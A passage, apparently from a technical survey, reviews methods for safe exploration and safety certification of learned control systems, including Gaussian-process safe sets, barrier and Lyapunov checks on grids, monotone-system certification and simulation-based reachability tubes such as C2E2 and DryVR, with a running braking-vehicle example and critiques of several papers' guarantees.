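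Bottero and colleagues also choose the next measurement differently. They look for a safe state x whose measurement would tell them most about whether some other state z is safe. Their measure of doubt about z is the entropy of the yes-or-no question "is z safe?", which they approximate by

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp( −(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2) )

The entropy H(z) is highest when the model gives z a 50% probability of being safe, and close to zero when the predicted margin is many standard deviations above or below the threshold. The value of measuring at x is the expected drop in H(z) under the model's predictions for the result. That drop depends on the posterior correlation between the function's values at x and z. If the correlation is zero, measuring at x does not reduce H(z), however uncertain the value at x is. SafeOpt instead ranks candidates by their own uncertainty.

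This method has a weaker guarantee. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. They do not prove that the set grows as far as it safely could, and they leave a result like SafeOpt's to future work.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* combines the two rules by taking the posterior's lower bound at every state and then extending it with a known Lipschitz constant. The extension helps wherever the lower bound falls more steeply than the margin can. In the vehicle example, the extension adds nothing after the second test, because the lower bound never falls faster than 2 m per km/h before it reaches zero.

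### Safe regions on the far side of a gap

Suppose a system is safe in two regions separated by unsafe states, and the seed is in one of them. From a state with margin m, the Lipschitz rule adds only states within a distance of m/L, and if L is valid, none of those states is unsafe. If speed is the only state variable, the expansion therefore stops before the first unsafe speed and never reaches the other region. With several state variables, there may be a path around the unsafe states.

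The posterior rule has a similar limit because correlation fades with distance. At a state far from all measurements only the prior is left, and with a prior mean of zero and a threshold of zero, that means a 50% chance of being safe. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, turn this into a bound. If a state's covariance with each of N measured states is at most δ, then

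P(safe) ≤ Φ( (Nδ/s² − T) / √(k − Nδ²/s²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, s² the noise variance, T the threshold and k the prior variance. The bound assumes measurements of ordinary size, with a mean square of at most 1.

Li and colleagues' example uses ten measurements, a noise variance of 0.01 and a fitted kernel with a length scale of 0.126. The algorithm admits a state only if its lower bound at two standard deviations is above zero, which corresponds to a probability of 97.7%. The bound rules out any state more than 0.563 from every measurement. The second safe region is over 0.7 away, and Li and colleagues conclude that conventional methods never explore it.

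The radius grows with the number of measurements N, so the theorem doesn't prove that the method can never reach the second region. With a hundred measurements and the same kernel, the radius is about 0.72, and the bound might no longer exclude that region. But the bound is a worst case, and Li and colleagues point out that the explorable region is smaller in practice. Their experiments on random one-dimensional functions support this, since the conventional method was still in its first region after 50 further measurements in every run.

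Data from a related task can extend the safe set across the gap. Li and colleagues model the new system's safety function as the sum of an earlier system's function and a separate correction, each with its own kernel. Measurements of the earlier system then reduce the uncertainty about the new one, even in regions where the new one is untested. Suppose that the vehicle's predecessor reliably stopped 0.5 m short from some distant speed, and that the difference between the two vehicles has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The lower bound, two standard deviations below the prediction, is 0.1 m, so the rule admits that speed. If the standard deviation were 0.3 m, the bound would be −0.1 m and the rule would exclude it.

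Li and colleagues compared this method with the conventional one on three kinds of synthetic problem. They counted the separate safe regions in which each method took at least one measurement.

| Problem | With data from a related task | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions, one dimension | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Random functions, two dimensions | 2.77 | 1.29 |
| Branin, a standard test function | 2 | 1 |

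Li and colleagues' comparison favours transfer because they kept only problems with at least two separate safe regions in the new task, each with a safe counterpart in the old one. The results therefore show that transfer can cross a gap between safe regions when the old task is a good guide, but they don't show how often it will be. On measurements from two related engines, with 13 inputs, transfer covered the safe region with far fewer new measurements than the conventional method. However, a more flexible model of how the engines relate was overconfident about safety, probably because it had too many parameters for the data. It classified unsafe states as safe until Li and colleagues refitted it after 100 measurements.

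### Getting there and back

The engineers on the test track can choose any starting speed for the next run, because each run ends with the vehicle at rest. A rover on a slope, by contrast, can only move to a neighbouring place, and a safe place may have no safe way out, like the flat floor of a crater with steep walls.

SafeMDP therefore visits a state only if the expansion rule admits it, the rover can reach it in one step from the previous safe set, and a path through admitted states leads from it back to that set. The algorithm finds the return paths by working backwards. It first collects the admitted states from which one action leads into the previous safe set. It then adds the admitted states from which one action leads to a state already collected, and repeats this step until it finds no more. A return path may include admitted states that the rover has never visited. This method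 requires knowing where each action leads. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known exactly and that only the safety of the terrain has to be learned.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* extends the condition to continuous motion, again with known dynamics. A place qualifies if some trajectory of limited duration starts in a known safe set, passes through the place and ends in the safe set without leaving the certified region. Some systems cannot explore everything under this condition. One example in the paper is a pendulum that can only turn anticlockwise and has an obstacle somewhere on its circle. By the time the pendulum got close enough to learn more about the obstacle, it could no longer avoid a collision. The paper's guarantee of full exploration therefore covers only systems that can be steered locally in any direction, a class that in the paper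 includes cars, wheeled robots and drones.

When motion is partly random, as when a rover skids on sand, the robot may not be able to follow a single planned path back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires each state to have an action for which every possible outcome stays within the admitted states and at least one brings the robot closer to the safe set. The method discards states that lack such an action and repeats the check, since each removal can invalidate others. From the remaining states, the robot returns with probability 1, although the return may take arbitrarily long. When the robot approaches a new state, it may end up next to its target, so every state where it might land must be safe and allow a return. The method admits states using the SafeOpt rule with the kernel distance in place of ordinary distance, so L is the upper bound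 on the RKHS norm.

They tested the method in simulation on a robot crossing a grid with hidden hazards. Each move had only a 35% chance of going as intended, and otherwise the robot slipped diagonally to one side. They compared the method with an earlier exploration algorithm that ignores randomness, modified to check the next intended state and replan if it looked unsafe. In 80 trials on eight maps, the new method reached the goal every time without a violation, while the older one succeeded in 35% of trials and violated the safety limit in 65%. A method with a true violation rate of 3.7% would still have a one in twenty chance of producing no violations in 80 trials. The new method was also given the exact slip probabilities, which a real rover would have to estimate.

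The results were less clear-cut in continuous space. There, Shinde and colleagues dropped the return condition to keep the computation manageable and used the posterior instead of the Lipschitz rule. In 425 runs per method, violations fell from 49.8% to 6.8% and successes rose from 41.8% to 70.4%. They attribute most of the remaining failures to poorly chosen kernel parameters.

In a further simulation, a robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. In 55 trials, the violation rate was 50.9% for the older method and 3.6% for the new one. When the new method assumed slightly more randomness, it had no violations, but its success rate fell from 81.8% to 76.4%. A real arm then did the same task with weighted crisp tubes in two arrangements and tipped none of them too far. This hardware test compared the new method only with a controller that ignored the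 tubes, so it shows that the method can run on a real arm but gives little evidence of how much safer it is than other careful methods.

### When the dynamics are uncertain too

The methods described so far learn an unknown constraint when the dynamics, or at least their probabilities, are known. With a learned dynamics model, the constraint is usually known and the dynamics are not. Yang and colleagues consider this case, using a model that lists several possible next states for each state and action. Their method alternates between two steps.

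First, it computes the largest feasible zone that the current model allows. Any state-action pair in this zone is safe to try, even if the true next state is the worst of those listed.

The method then collects data throughout the zone and shortens the model's lists. The system is deterministic and free of noise, so inside the zone a single observation reduces a list to the true next state. Outside the zone, where there are no observations, the method removes a candidate next state x′ for a pair z if some other pair z₂ has no candidate within L·d(z, z₂) of x′. No function with Lipschitz constant L could then map z to x′ and also agree with the model at z₂.

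Data from inside the zone affect the model outside it only through this removal, so with an infinite L the zone would stop growing after the first round. With a finite L, shorter lists allow a larger zone, and the new data from that zone shorten the lists again. The process ends at what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest that the model allows and the model is the most precise that the zone's data allow. Pairs outside the final zone may well be safe, but further safe data cannot show this without a stronger smoothness assumption.

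Yang and colleagues ran the method on three simulated systems and compared the final zone with the largest one possible under the true dynamics.

| System | Rounds | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass moved by setting its acceleration) | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

There were no violations. The zone could reach its full size without the model becoming exact everywhere. On the double integrator, the model still listed an average of 5.6 wrong next states for each pair outside the largest possible zone. The pendulum may have reached only 52% because the equilibrium itself is smaller than the largest possible zone, or because the method stopped before reaching the equilibrium. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Finding every removable candidate is NP-hard, meaning that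 no efficient algorithm is known, so Yang and colleagues use a faster test that misses some.

The outcome depended heavily on how much was known at the start. On the double integrator, the model was initially exact in a small region around the target. When Yang and colleagues shrank that region to a single point, the final share fell from 100% to 0.04%.

The size of the zone depended just as heavily on L. The true Lipschitz constant of the double integrator is 1.73. With L = 1.90 the zone still reached 100%, but with L = 2.00 it stopped at 1.08%. The grid probably explains the sudden drop. All states and actions are whole numbers, so the distance between two next states can be 1.41 or 2, but nothing in between. For neighbouring pairs, L = 1.73 and L = 1.90 therefore rule out the same candidates, while L = 2.00 also allows those at a distance of 2. On the pendulum, raising L from 3 to 4 shrank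 the zone from 52% to 8.6%.

When a system's constant L is unknown, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. But lowering L tends to enlarge the zone even after L falls below the true value, so engineers cannot use the zone's size to decide when to stop.

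## How can checks at finitely many states certify a whole region?

Safe exploration methods assess the safety of each state separately, usually on a grid. To certify a whole region, engineers need a condition on a single step that guarantees safety at all later times if it holds everywhere in the region. They also need a reason that checking this condition at finitely many states is enough.

### One step that settles all later steps

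A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system the total energy is often a good choice. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a textbook theorem about the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. If every step from a state in this set, other than the target itself, lowers V,

V(fπ(x)) < V(x)

then the set is a region of attraction. The system cannot leave the set, because V would have to rise above c. It also settles at the target. V keeps falling, and it cannot level off at a positive value, because with continuous dynamics there would then be a state from which a step no longer lowers V.

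The condition on a barrier function is weaker. A barrier function h is positive at every unsafe state, and the states with h(x) ≤ 0 form the set to certify. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, require

h(fπ(x)) ≤ (1 − α) · h(x)

for every state in the set, with α between 0 and 1. If h(x) is zero or negative, so is the right-hand side, and the next state is therefore in the set too. The same holds for the step after that, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, though it need not settle anywhere.

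For the braking vehicle, a natural barrier function is the road it still needs minus the road it still has:

h = v²/(2a) − d

Here v is the speed, d the distance to the barrier and a the assumed deceleration. At 50 km/h and a = 8 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.06 m to stop. If it has 12.56 m, h is −0.5 m. After half a second of braking at that rate, it needs 6.11 m and has 6.61 m, so h is still −0.5 m. If the brakes achieve only 7 m/s², h rises to +0.26 m in that time. Checking single steps therefore reveals the problem without simulating the whole run.

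Both conditions require a suitable function, and a check may fail simply because the function was a poor choice. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the value function from reinforcement learning, which gives the total future cost from each state. If every state away from the target has a positive cost, this total falls with each step.

### From grid points to the states between them

In the grid that Berkenkamp and colleagues check, every state x lies within a distance τ of a grid point g. They measure distance in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. The change in V during one step from x splits into three parts:

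V(fπ(x)) − V(x) = [V(fπ(x)) − V(fπ(g))] + [V(fπ(g)) − V(g)] + [V(g) − V(x)]

The middle bracket is the change at the grid point, which engineers can check. The other two compare x with g, and Lipschitz constants limit them. Between g and x, the state differs by at most τ and the action by at most L_π·τ, where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. The input to the dynamics therefore differs by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then differs by at most L_f times that amount, and V by at most L_V times that again. The last bracket is at most L_V·τ. Together, the two brackets add at most L_Δ·τ, where

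L_Δ = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_V

If V falls by more than L_Δ·τ at every grid point, it must also fall at every state in between.

With a learned model, nobody knows fπ(g) exactly, even at the grid point. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the highest value of V that the error bound permits, so the check becomes

V(μ(g)) + L_V · β · σ(g) + L_Δ · τ < V(g)

where μ(g) is the predicted next state, σ(g) its standard deviation and β the multiplier from the error bound. The second term shrinks with more data and the third with a finer grid. Adding grid points costs only computing time, but it cannot make up for missing measurements, whose number and placement are a separate question.

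A state near the edge of the region may have its nearest grid point just outside, so the check should include those points too, although the published theorem covers only grid points inside the region. The check cannot succeed close to the target, where V is smaller than the required decrease. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that an initial policy already stabilises the system in a small set around the target, and count that set as passed.

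### What the grid costs

Suppose all the Lipschitz constants are 1 and τ is 0.01. Then L_Δ is 3, so V must fall by more than 0.03 at every grid point. To cover a region where each of q state variables runs from −1 to 1, the grid needs a spacing of 2τ/q in each direction, which gives (q/τ)^q points.

| Numbers in the state | Grid points | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
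| 3 | 27 million | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 hours |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500 years |

A system that lowers V by only 0.015 per step would need a grid twice as fine, with 2^q times as many points. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this curse of dimensionality and suggest using a fine grid only where necessary.

One test of the method used a simulated inverted pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The starting model had too low a mass and no friction, and the best policy for that model was stable only in a small region. The algorithm then trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 units each, taking measurements only inside the region it had certified so far. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true stable region,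 and the pendulum had never fallen.

The experiment did not use the error bound that the theorem requires. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theoretical β too conservative and fixed it at 2. This gives high confidence at each state separately, but the theorem needs the bound to hold at all states at once. With thousands of grid points, the bound could fail at one of them even if the chance of error at each is small. The experiment shows that the method can work on a system whose state is described by two numbers, but the theorem's guarantee did not apply to the certified region.

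### Fewer samples away from the edge

The same argument works for barrier functions, and there the grid can be coarser in some places than in others. Mulagaleti and Del Prete check a slightly stricter condition at each sample, h(fπ(x)) ≤ (1 − α)h(x) − δ, and conclude a weaker one between samples, with a larger value ᾱ in place of α. Deep inside the set h is strongly negative, so the gap between the two conditions is wide and the samples can be further apart. In a layer where h is at most γ, with γ negative, every state must have a sample within

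ε = ( δ + (ᾱ − α)·|γ| ) / ( L_h·L_f + (1 − ᾱ)·L_h )

where L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of the dynamics under the policy.

Their example is a system with two state numbers that has to stay within a ring, and a small neural network serves as the barrier function. With α = 0.2, ᾱ = 0.4, δ = 0.01 and their estimated constants, the formula allows a distance of 0.0034 near the edge of the set and 0.032 where h is −0.5. Dividing the set into layers reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 19:

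| ᾱ | Samples with one spacing | Samples with layers | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 11 |

The largest of these layered checks took 15 seconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. The proof needs L_f to be an upper bound on the true constant, but Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimated it as the steepest change they found between sampled pairs of states, which gives a lower bound. They also evaluate the true dynamics exactly and leave uncertain systems to future work. With a learned model, engineers would have to add L_h times the model's error bound to the left-hand side of the check.

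Samples can also be random. If N random samples from a layer all pass, then with confidence 1 − θ the failing states fill at most a fraction 7 ln(2/θ) / (3(N − 1)) of the layer's volume. A region that small cannot contain a large ball, so every failing state lies close to a passing one, and the Lipschitz argument covers the distance between them. The number of samples needed still grows with dimension. For a cube and θ = 0.001, random sampling needs about eleven times as many points as a regular grid in two dimensions and about the same number in six. It needs fewer points only in higher dimensions, where both numbers are usually too large to be practical.

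### Building the barrier function from the samples

Mulagaleti and Del Prete train a barrier function first and check it afterwards. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, do both at once, using recorded steps of the system and a known Lipschitz constant L. They join the sampled states into triangles, or into the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. The barrier function W is linear on each triangle, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. An optimiser chooses those values so that at each corner x of each triangle

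W(next state of x) − γ·W(x) + b·L·c < 0

Here b limits the slope of W, c is the length of the triangle's longest side and γ ≥ 0 is a factor chosen for that triangle.

Any state inside a triangle is a weighted average of its corners. The Lipschitz constant L bounds the distance between that state's next state and the same weighted average of the corners' next states by L·c, so the values of W at these two points differ by at most b·L·c. The condition therefore holds throughout the triangle. Strong and colleagues call the guarantee deterministic because it doesn't involve probability. It requires exact measurements and a valid L.

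In tests on systems with two state variables, the method needed 441 recorded steps for a linear system and 10,201 for a nonlinear one with L = 4.05. The steps for the nonlinear system were spaced 0.02 apart in each direction, but even at that density, L·c is 0.115 in a region only 2 wide. The resulting safe set was still larger than the best one obtained from a simple quadratic Lyapunov function and the known equations.

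Because b·L·c is positive, the method can find only sets that are contractive at the boundary, meaning that a step from the edge always leads inside. If the braking vehicle's true deceleration is exactly the assumed 8 m/s², however, h stays constant during braking. A vehicle with just enough road to stop then remains on the edge of the safe set until it stops. It is safe, but the method cannot certify it, however densely the states are sampled.

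Engineers could instead build h with an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s². Each tenth of a second of braking at the true 8 m/s² would then lower h by 19 cm at 50 km/h but only 9 mm at 1 m/s, so the samples would have to be much denser at low speeds.

Higher dimensions are a problem here too. Strong and colleagues report that the standard triangulation becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although recent methods have reached 17 dimensions.

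### Cells and transition probabilities

Engineers can also certify a region without a Lyapunov or barrier function. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) divide the region into cells and bound the probability that a step from anywhere in one cell ends in another. The system they study is deterministic, so these probabilities reflect uncertainty about the learned model.

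Suppose a Gaussian process predicts that every state in cell A moves into cell B, at least 0.1 from B's edge in both coordinates. If the prediction error in each coordinate stays below 0.1 with probability 99% throughout A, the probability of reaching B is at least 0.99², or 98%. If all the predictions lie outside B, at least 0.1 away in both coordinates, the probability of reaching B is at most 2%. If the predictions straddle the edge of B, the bounds are 0 and 1, which give no information. Smaller cells make this case less common.

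A standard algorithm then computes the lowest and highest probability of meeting the safety requirement from each cell. It sorts the cells into those that meet the requirement, those that do not and those it cannot decide. The requirement can be more complex than avoiding unsafe states. In one case study, an aircraft must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and if it enters a restricted area, it must visit another place before reaching the goal.

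| Case study | Data points | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear system, 2 state numbers | 2,000 | 16,384 | 38 minutes |
| Aircraft, 3 state numbers | 100,000 | 309,092 | 35 hours |

For the aircraft, the algorithm started with 280 cells and repeatedly split those it could not decide. The certified share of the region rose from 21% to 49%, and the share ruled out rose from 18% to 26%. After 35 hours, about a quarter was still undecided.

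More data narrowed the gap between the lower and upper probabilities, but with diminishing returns. On a linear system, the average gap with 100 data points was 48 times as wide as with the known dynamics. It was 24 times as wide with 500 points and 16 times as wide with 2,000.

Skovbekk and colleagues compared their cell method with polynomial barrier functions on the same system with 500 points. Over five steps, the cell method certified some of the starting cells and the barrier functions certified none. This result is weak evidence about the barrier functions described above, which are not polynomials and which their designers fitted to the whole region at once.

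The error bound behind these probabilities requires an upper limit on the RKHS norm, which engineers have no established way to derive. Skovbekk and colleagues propose dividing the function's largest absolute value by the square root of the kernel's smallest value in the region. This formula is wrong, and the margin curve constructed earlier is a counterexample. That curve passes the test at v₀ but overruns by 39 cm at a speed 0.46 km/h higher. Between those two speeds, its largest absolute value is 0.5 and the smallest kernel value is 0.9, so the formula gives a limit of 0.53, but the curve's actual norm is 2.

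The error is in the last step of the proof. The norm is at most c if c²·k(x, x′) − f(x)·f(x′) is a valid kernel, which is a condition on whole matrices of values, but the proof checks only that each entry is non-negative. The rest of the method still works if engineers have a valid upper bound on the norm from another source. The case studies show realistically how much computation the method needs, but their certified percentages do not have the guarantee that the paper claims.

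### Order instead of distance

Every method so far limits how much neighbouring states can differ. For some systems, engineers instead know that a higher starting state always leads to a higher final state, which lets them transfer a safety result across any distance.

A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. That is, x ≤ y and u ≤ w imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, w), where ≤ holds in every coordinate. For differentiable dynamics on a convex region, this holds exactly when every partial derivative of f is nonnegative. The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning that if a state is unsafe, so is every state at least as high in all coordinates. Limits such as a maximum concentration or traffic density define unsafe sets of this kind.

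Under these two conditions, a safe run from one state certifies every starting state below it. If x is below y, the run from x stays below the run from y at every step. So if the run from x ever became unsafe, the run from y would be unsafe at that step too.

The braking vehicle meets both conditions if its state consists of its speed and the distance already travelled, and if the brakes produce the same deceleration at every speed. A faster vehicle is then always at least as far along the road as a slower one that started from the same point. The test at v₀, which certified speeds within 0.25 km/h of v₀ under the smoothness assumption, now certifies every lower speed down to zero, but no speed above v₀.

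Monotonicity fails if the vehicle has an emergency brake that engages only above 50 km/h. A car at 51 km/h may then stop well before one at 49 km/h.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, extend the idea to safety for all later time. They prove that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a barrier function that is itself monotone. To check such a function B on a rectangular cell, engineers need only two of its corners:

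If B(lowest corner) ≤ δ, then B(next state of the highest corner) ≤ δ.

If any state in the cell belongs to the certified set, where B ≤ δ, then so does the lowest corner. The next state of any point in the cell lies below the next state of the highest corner. The implication checked at these two corners therefore holds for the whole cell, whatever its size or dimension. Alavi and colleagues also use a K-step-ahead version, which allows larger cells.

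One approach is to train a neural network that is monotone by construction and split the cells where the check fails. If the number of initial cells does not grow with the dimension n, the number of simulator queries grows only linearly with n.

| System | State numbers | Steps K | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2 | 2 | 9 | 5 seconds |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
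| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Power grid oscillators | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

A method based on Lipschitz constants needed a million samples for the population model with two state variables, and it did not finish within twelve hours when the model had three.

All the query counts that Alavi and colleagues report for their method equal n + 3K + 1, so looking further ahead requires more queries. But it can save far more queries than it adds. For a traffic model with only two state variables and K = 1, the algorithm had to refine four cells into 103,000.

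The queries go to a simulator that returns the true next state. With a learned model, engineers could instead take the predicted next state of the highest corner and add the model's error bound. The result is at least as high as the true next state in every coordinate. The model would then need to be accurate only at the corners, but engineers would still have to know that the real system is monotone.

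Monotonicity usually has to be known from physics or from the structure of the system, because no finite number of tests can establish it. A single pair of tests can refute it, if the higher starting state leads to a lower value in any coordinate. Traffic networks, queues and some chemical reaction networks are monotone, but systems in which one quantity suppresses another generally are not.

The inverted pendulum fails both conditions. It can fall to either side, so its unsafe set is not upper-closed. To keep it upright, the controller must push back harder the further it leans, so a larger angle now means a lower angular velocity at the next step.

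Alavi and colleagues argue that the restriction is mild because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one that separates reinforcing influences from suppressing ones. But to build the larger system, engineers need to know which type each influence is, and they cannot learn this from simulator queries alone.

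## When does one safe run show that nearby starts are safe?

Few systems are monotone, but engineers can often bound how far apart two runs drift. If a run stays a metre clear of every unsafe state, and all runs that start nearby stay within half a metre of it, then those runs are safe too. This argument doesn't require a barrier function or checking single steps on a grid, but it covers only times up to a chosen horizon T.

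### A tube around one run

Let ξ(x, t) be the state at time t of the run that starts from x under the fixed policy. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, call a continuous function β a discrepancy function if

|ξ(x, t) − ξ(x′, t)| ≤ β(x, x′, t)

for all starts and times, and if β shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x. Because of the second condition, engineers can make the bound as tight as they like by choosing starts that are closer together.

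For the braking vehicle, we can derive such a function from physics. If the brakes produce the same deceleration at every speed, two vehicles that pass the mark with speeds Δv apart keep that difference while they brake, so after t seconds their positions are at most Δv·t apart. At 8 m/s², a vehicle takes 1.77 s to stop from 51 km/h, so a difference of 1 km/h adds at most the 0.49 m calculated earlier. A run from 50 km/h that stops 0.5 m short therefore shows that every speed up to 51 km/h is safe. This range is four times what the assumed limit of 2 m per km/h allowed, and the improvement comes entirely from what the engineers know about the brakes.

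To certify a whole set of starts, Fan and Mitra use the following procedure:

1. Cover the set with balls of a chosen radius.
2. Simulate one run from the centre of each ball.
3. Widen the run at each moment by the largest β for any start in the ball. The result is a tube that contains every run from the ball.
4. If the tube misses the unsafe set, remove the ball from the list. If the simulated run itself enters the unsafe set, report it as a counterexample and stop. Otherwise, replace the ball with smaller ones of half the radius and repeat.

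The set is safe once the list is empty. The procedure will finish if every run clears the unsafe set by some positive distance, however small, but it may split balls forever if a run just touches the edge of the unsafe set.

### Runs that separate and runs that converge

Suppose a differential equation ẋ = F(x) gives the state's rate of change, and F has Lipschitz constant L. The distance between two runs then grows by at most L times itself per second, which leads to the discrepancy function

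β(x, x′, t) = |x − x′| · e^(Lt)

If the distance between two runs grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second, runs that start 0.01 apart can be 1.48 apart after 10 seconds. If the distance instead shrinks at that rate, they end up 0.00007 apart.

The growth rate determines how many runs engineers need. Suppose the starts fill an interval of length 1 and the tube may extend at most 0.1 to either side of the simulated run:

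| Horizon | Runs needed at +0.5 per second | Runs needed at −0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 61 | 5 |
| 10 seconds | 743 | 5 |
| 20 seconds | 110,133 | 5 |

With four state variables, the numbers for 10 seconds become 3 × 10¹¹ and 625. A system is contracting if any two of its runs get closer together over time. Its tubes are widest at the start, so a longer horizon does not shrink the neighbourhood that a run can certify, as long as the run stays clear of the unsafe set. In a diverging system, each additional second shrinks the neighbourhood by a constant factor.

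Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study methods that use randomly sampled runs to estimate the set of states a system can occupy at time T. They prove that no such method can avoid the effect of divergence in the worst case. Locating the set to within a distance r then requires a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. They suggest that exploiting contraction could reduce this number for particular systems.

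The Lipschitz constant can't be used to detect contraction because it measures the size of the change without its sign. The system ẋ = −0.5x has L = 0.5, so the formula above gives a bound of 1.48 on the distance between its runs, which actually shrinks to 0.00007. Fan and Mitra therefore use the Jacobian, the matrix of F's partial derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is the fastest rate at which very close runs can separate at a given state, and this rate can be negative. For each short time step, their algorithm uses L to compute a coarse region guaranteed to contain the tube. It then finds an upper bound on the eigenvalue over that region and widens or narrows the tube at that rate.

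The rate can change sign along a run. Two runs that start 0.01 apart are 0.074 apart after one second at a rate of +2, and 0.0008 apart after nine more seconds at −0.5. Engineers therefore have to check the tube at every moment, not just at the end.

The result also depends on the choice of distance measure. For example, a controller might pull a mass towards a set point, with ẋ = v and v̇ = −4x − v. The oscillations decay at a rate of 0.5 per second, but the eigenvalue rule gives a growth rate of +1.08 because the plain distance between two runs can rise briefly during a swing. At that rate, the bound on the distance between runs that start 0.01 apart grows to almost 500 after 10 seconds. In suitable coordinates that combine position and velocity, the rate is −0.5 and the bound after 10 seconds is 0.00014. Fan and Mitra's method includes such changes of coordinates.

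In *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017) describe this approach as the core of C2E2, their verification tool for systems with known equations. If the equations are correct, C2E2's tubes contain every run from the chosen starts.

### Learning the bound from a simulator

Engineers often have a simulator of a vehicle but no equations that they could analyse. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, developed the DryVR tool for this case. It needs the rules for switching between modes such as cruising and braking, but treats the motion within each mode as a black box. For each mode it looks for two numbers K and γ such that any two runs satisfy

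distance at time t ≤ (distance at the start) · K · e^(γt)

Dividing by the starting distance and taking logarithms gives

ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ γt + ln K

Each pair of runs, observed at one time, is now a point in a plane, with time on one axis and the logarithm of the distance ratio on the other. Finding K and γ means finding a line that no point lies above. Fan and colleagues call this line a linear separator, and a linear program finds it quickly.

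Many lines satisfy the condition, and the choice among them affects how wide the tube is. Suppose two runs are twice as far apart after 5 seconds as at the start, and half as far apart as at the start after 10 seconds. DryVR's published rule requires a line that is as low as possible at the final time. For these runs, K is at least 8 for every such line, so the tube begins at least eight times as wide as the ball of starts. The rule in the overview by Fan, Qi and Mitra instead minimises the area under K·e^(γt), which gives K = 2 and γ = 0.

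In the 2017 experiments, Fan and colleagues learned bounds for dozens of modes and tested them on pairs from 1,000 new runs. With more than 10 training runs, the bounds held at 96% of the tested points, where a point is one pair at one moment. With more than 20, they held at over 99.9%. Each run had between 100 and 10,000 moments, so failures at 0.1% of the points could in principle mean one brief violation in every pair.

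With these bounds, DryVR verified an overtaking manoeuvre in three and a half minutes on a laptop. Fan, Qi and Mitra studied emergency braking from 30 m/s, dividing gaps of 40 to 50 m and reaction times of 0.7 to 2.4 s into 170 combinations. For each one, DryVR either found no collision or gave an upper limit on the collision speed. For gaps of 40 to 41 m and reaction times of 2.3 to 2.4 s, the limit was 17.5 m/s.

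### What 691 samples can show

Fan and colleagues also derive how many samples the method needs. Suppose a line fails for more than a fraction ε of cases. The probability that k independent samples all miss those cases is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is no more than e^(−εk). This is at most δ if

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that makes 691 samples.

The argument is valid for a line chosen before sampling, but DryVR fits the line to the same samples. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives a formula that allows for fitting. For a line with two fitted numbers, the formula requires 920 samples for 99.9% confidence, and 691 samples give 99.2%. The samples must also be independent. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, but at most ten pairs can have no run in common. With ten independent samples, the formula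 can show only that the violation rate is at most 62%, at 99.9% confidence. The evidence for DryVR's accuracy therefore comes from the 1,000 test runs, not the theorem.

Even with enough samples, up to 1% of cases may violate the learned bound, and those may be the unsafe ones. Suppose engineers sample starting speeds evenly between 40 and 60 km/h, and a rounding fault in the software releases the brakes in a band 0.02 km/h wide. There is a one in four chance that none of 691 random pairs includes a speed in that band. The fitted bound would then show no sign of the fault, and the tubes could show every speed as safe. Every vehicle in the band would hit the barrier, yet the 1% limit would still hold because the fault affects only 0.2% of pairs.

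DryVR's soundness theorem assumes that the learned bounds hold for all runs. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, object that without this assumption the method provides no quantitative information about safety. The 1% limit cannot replace the assumption, because it applies to random pairs of runs, whereas a tube surrounds one particular run. Violations that are rare overall could all involve that run.

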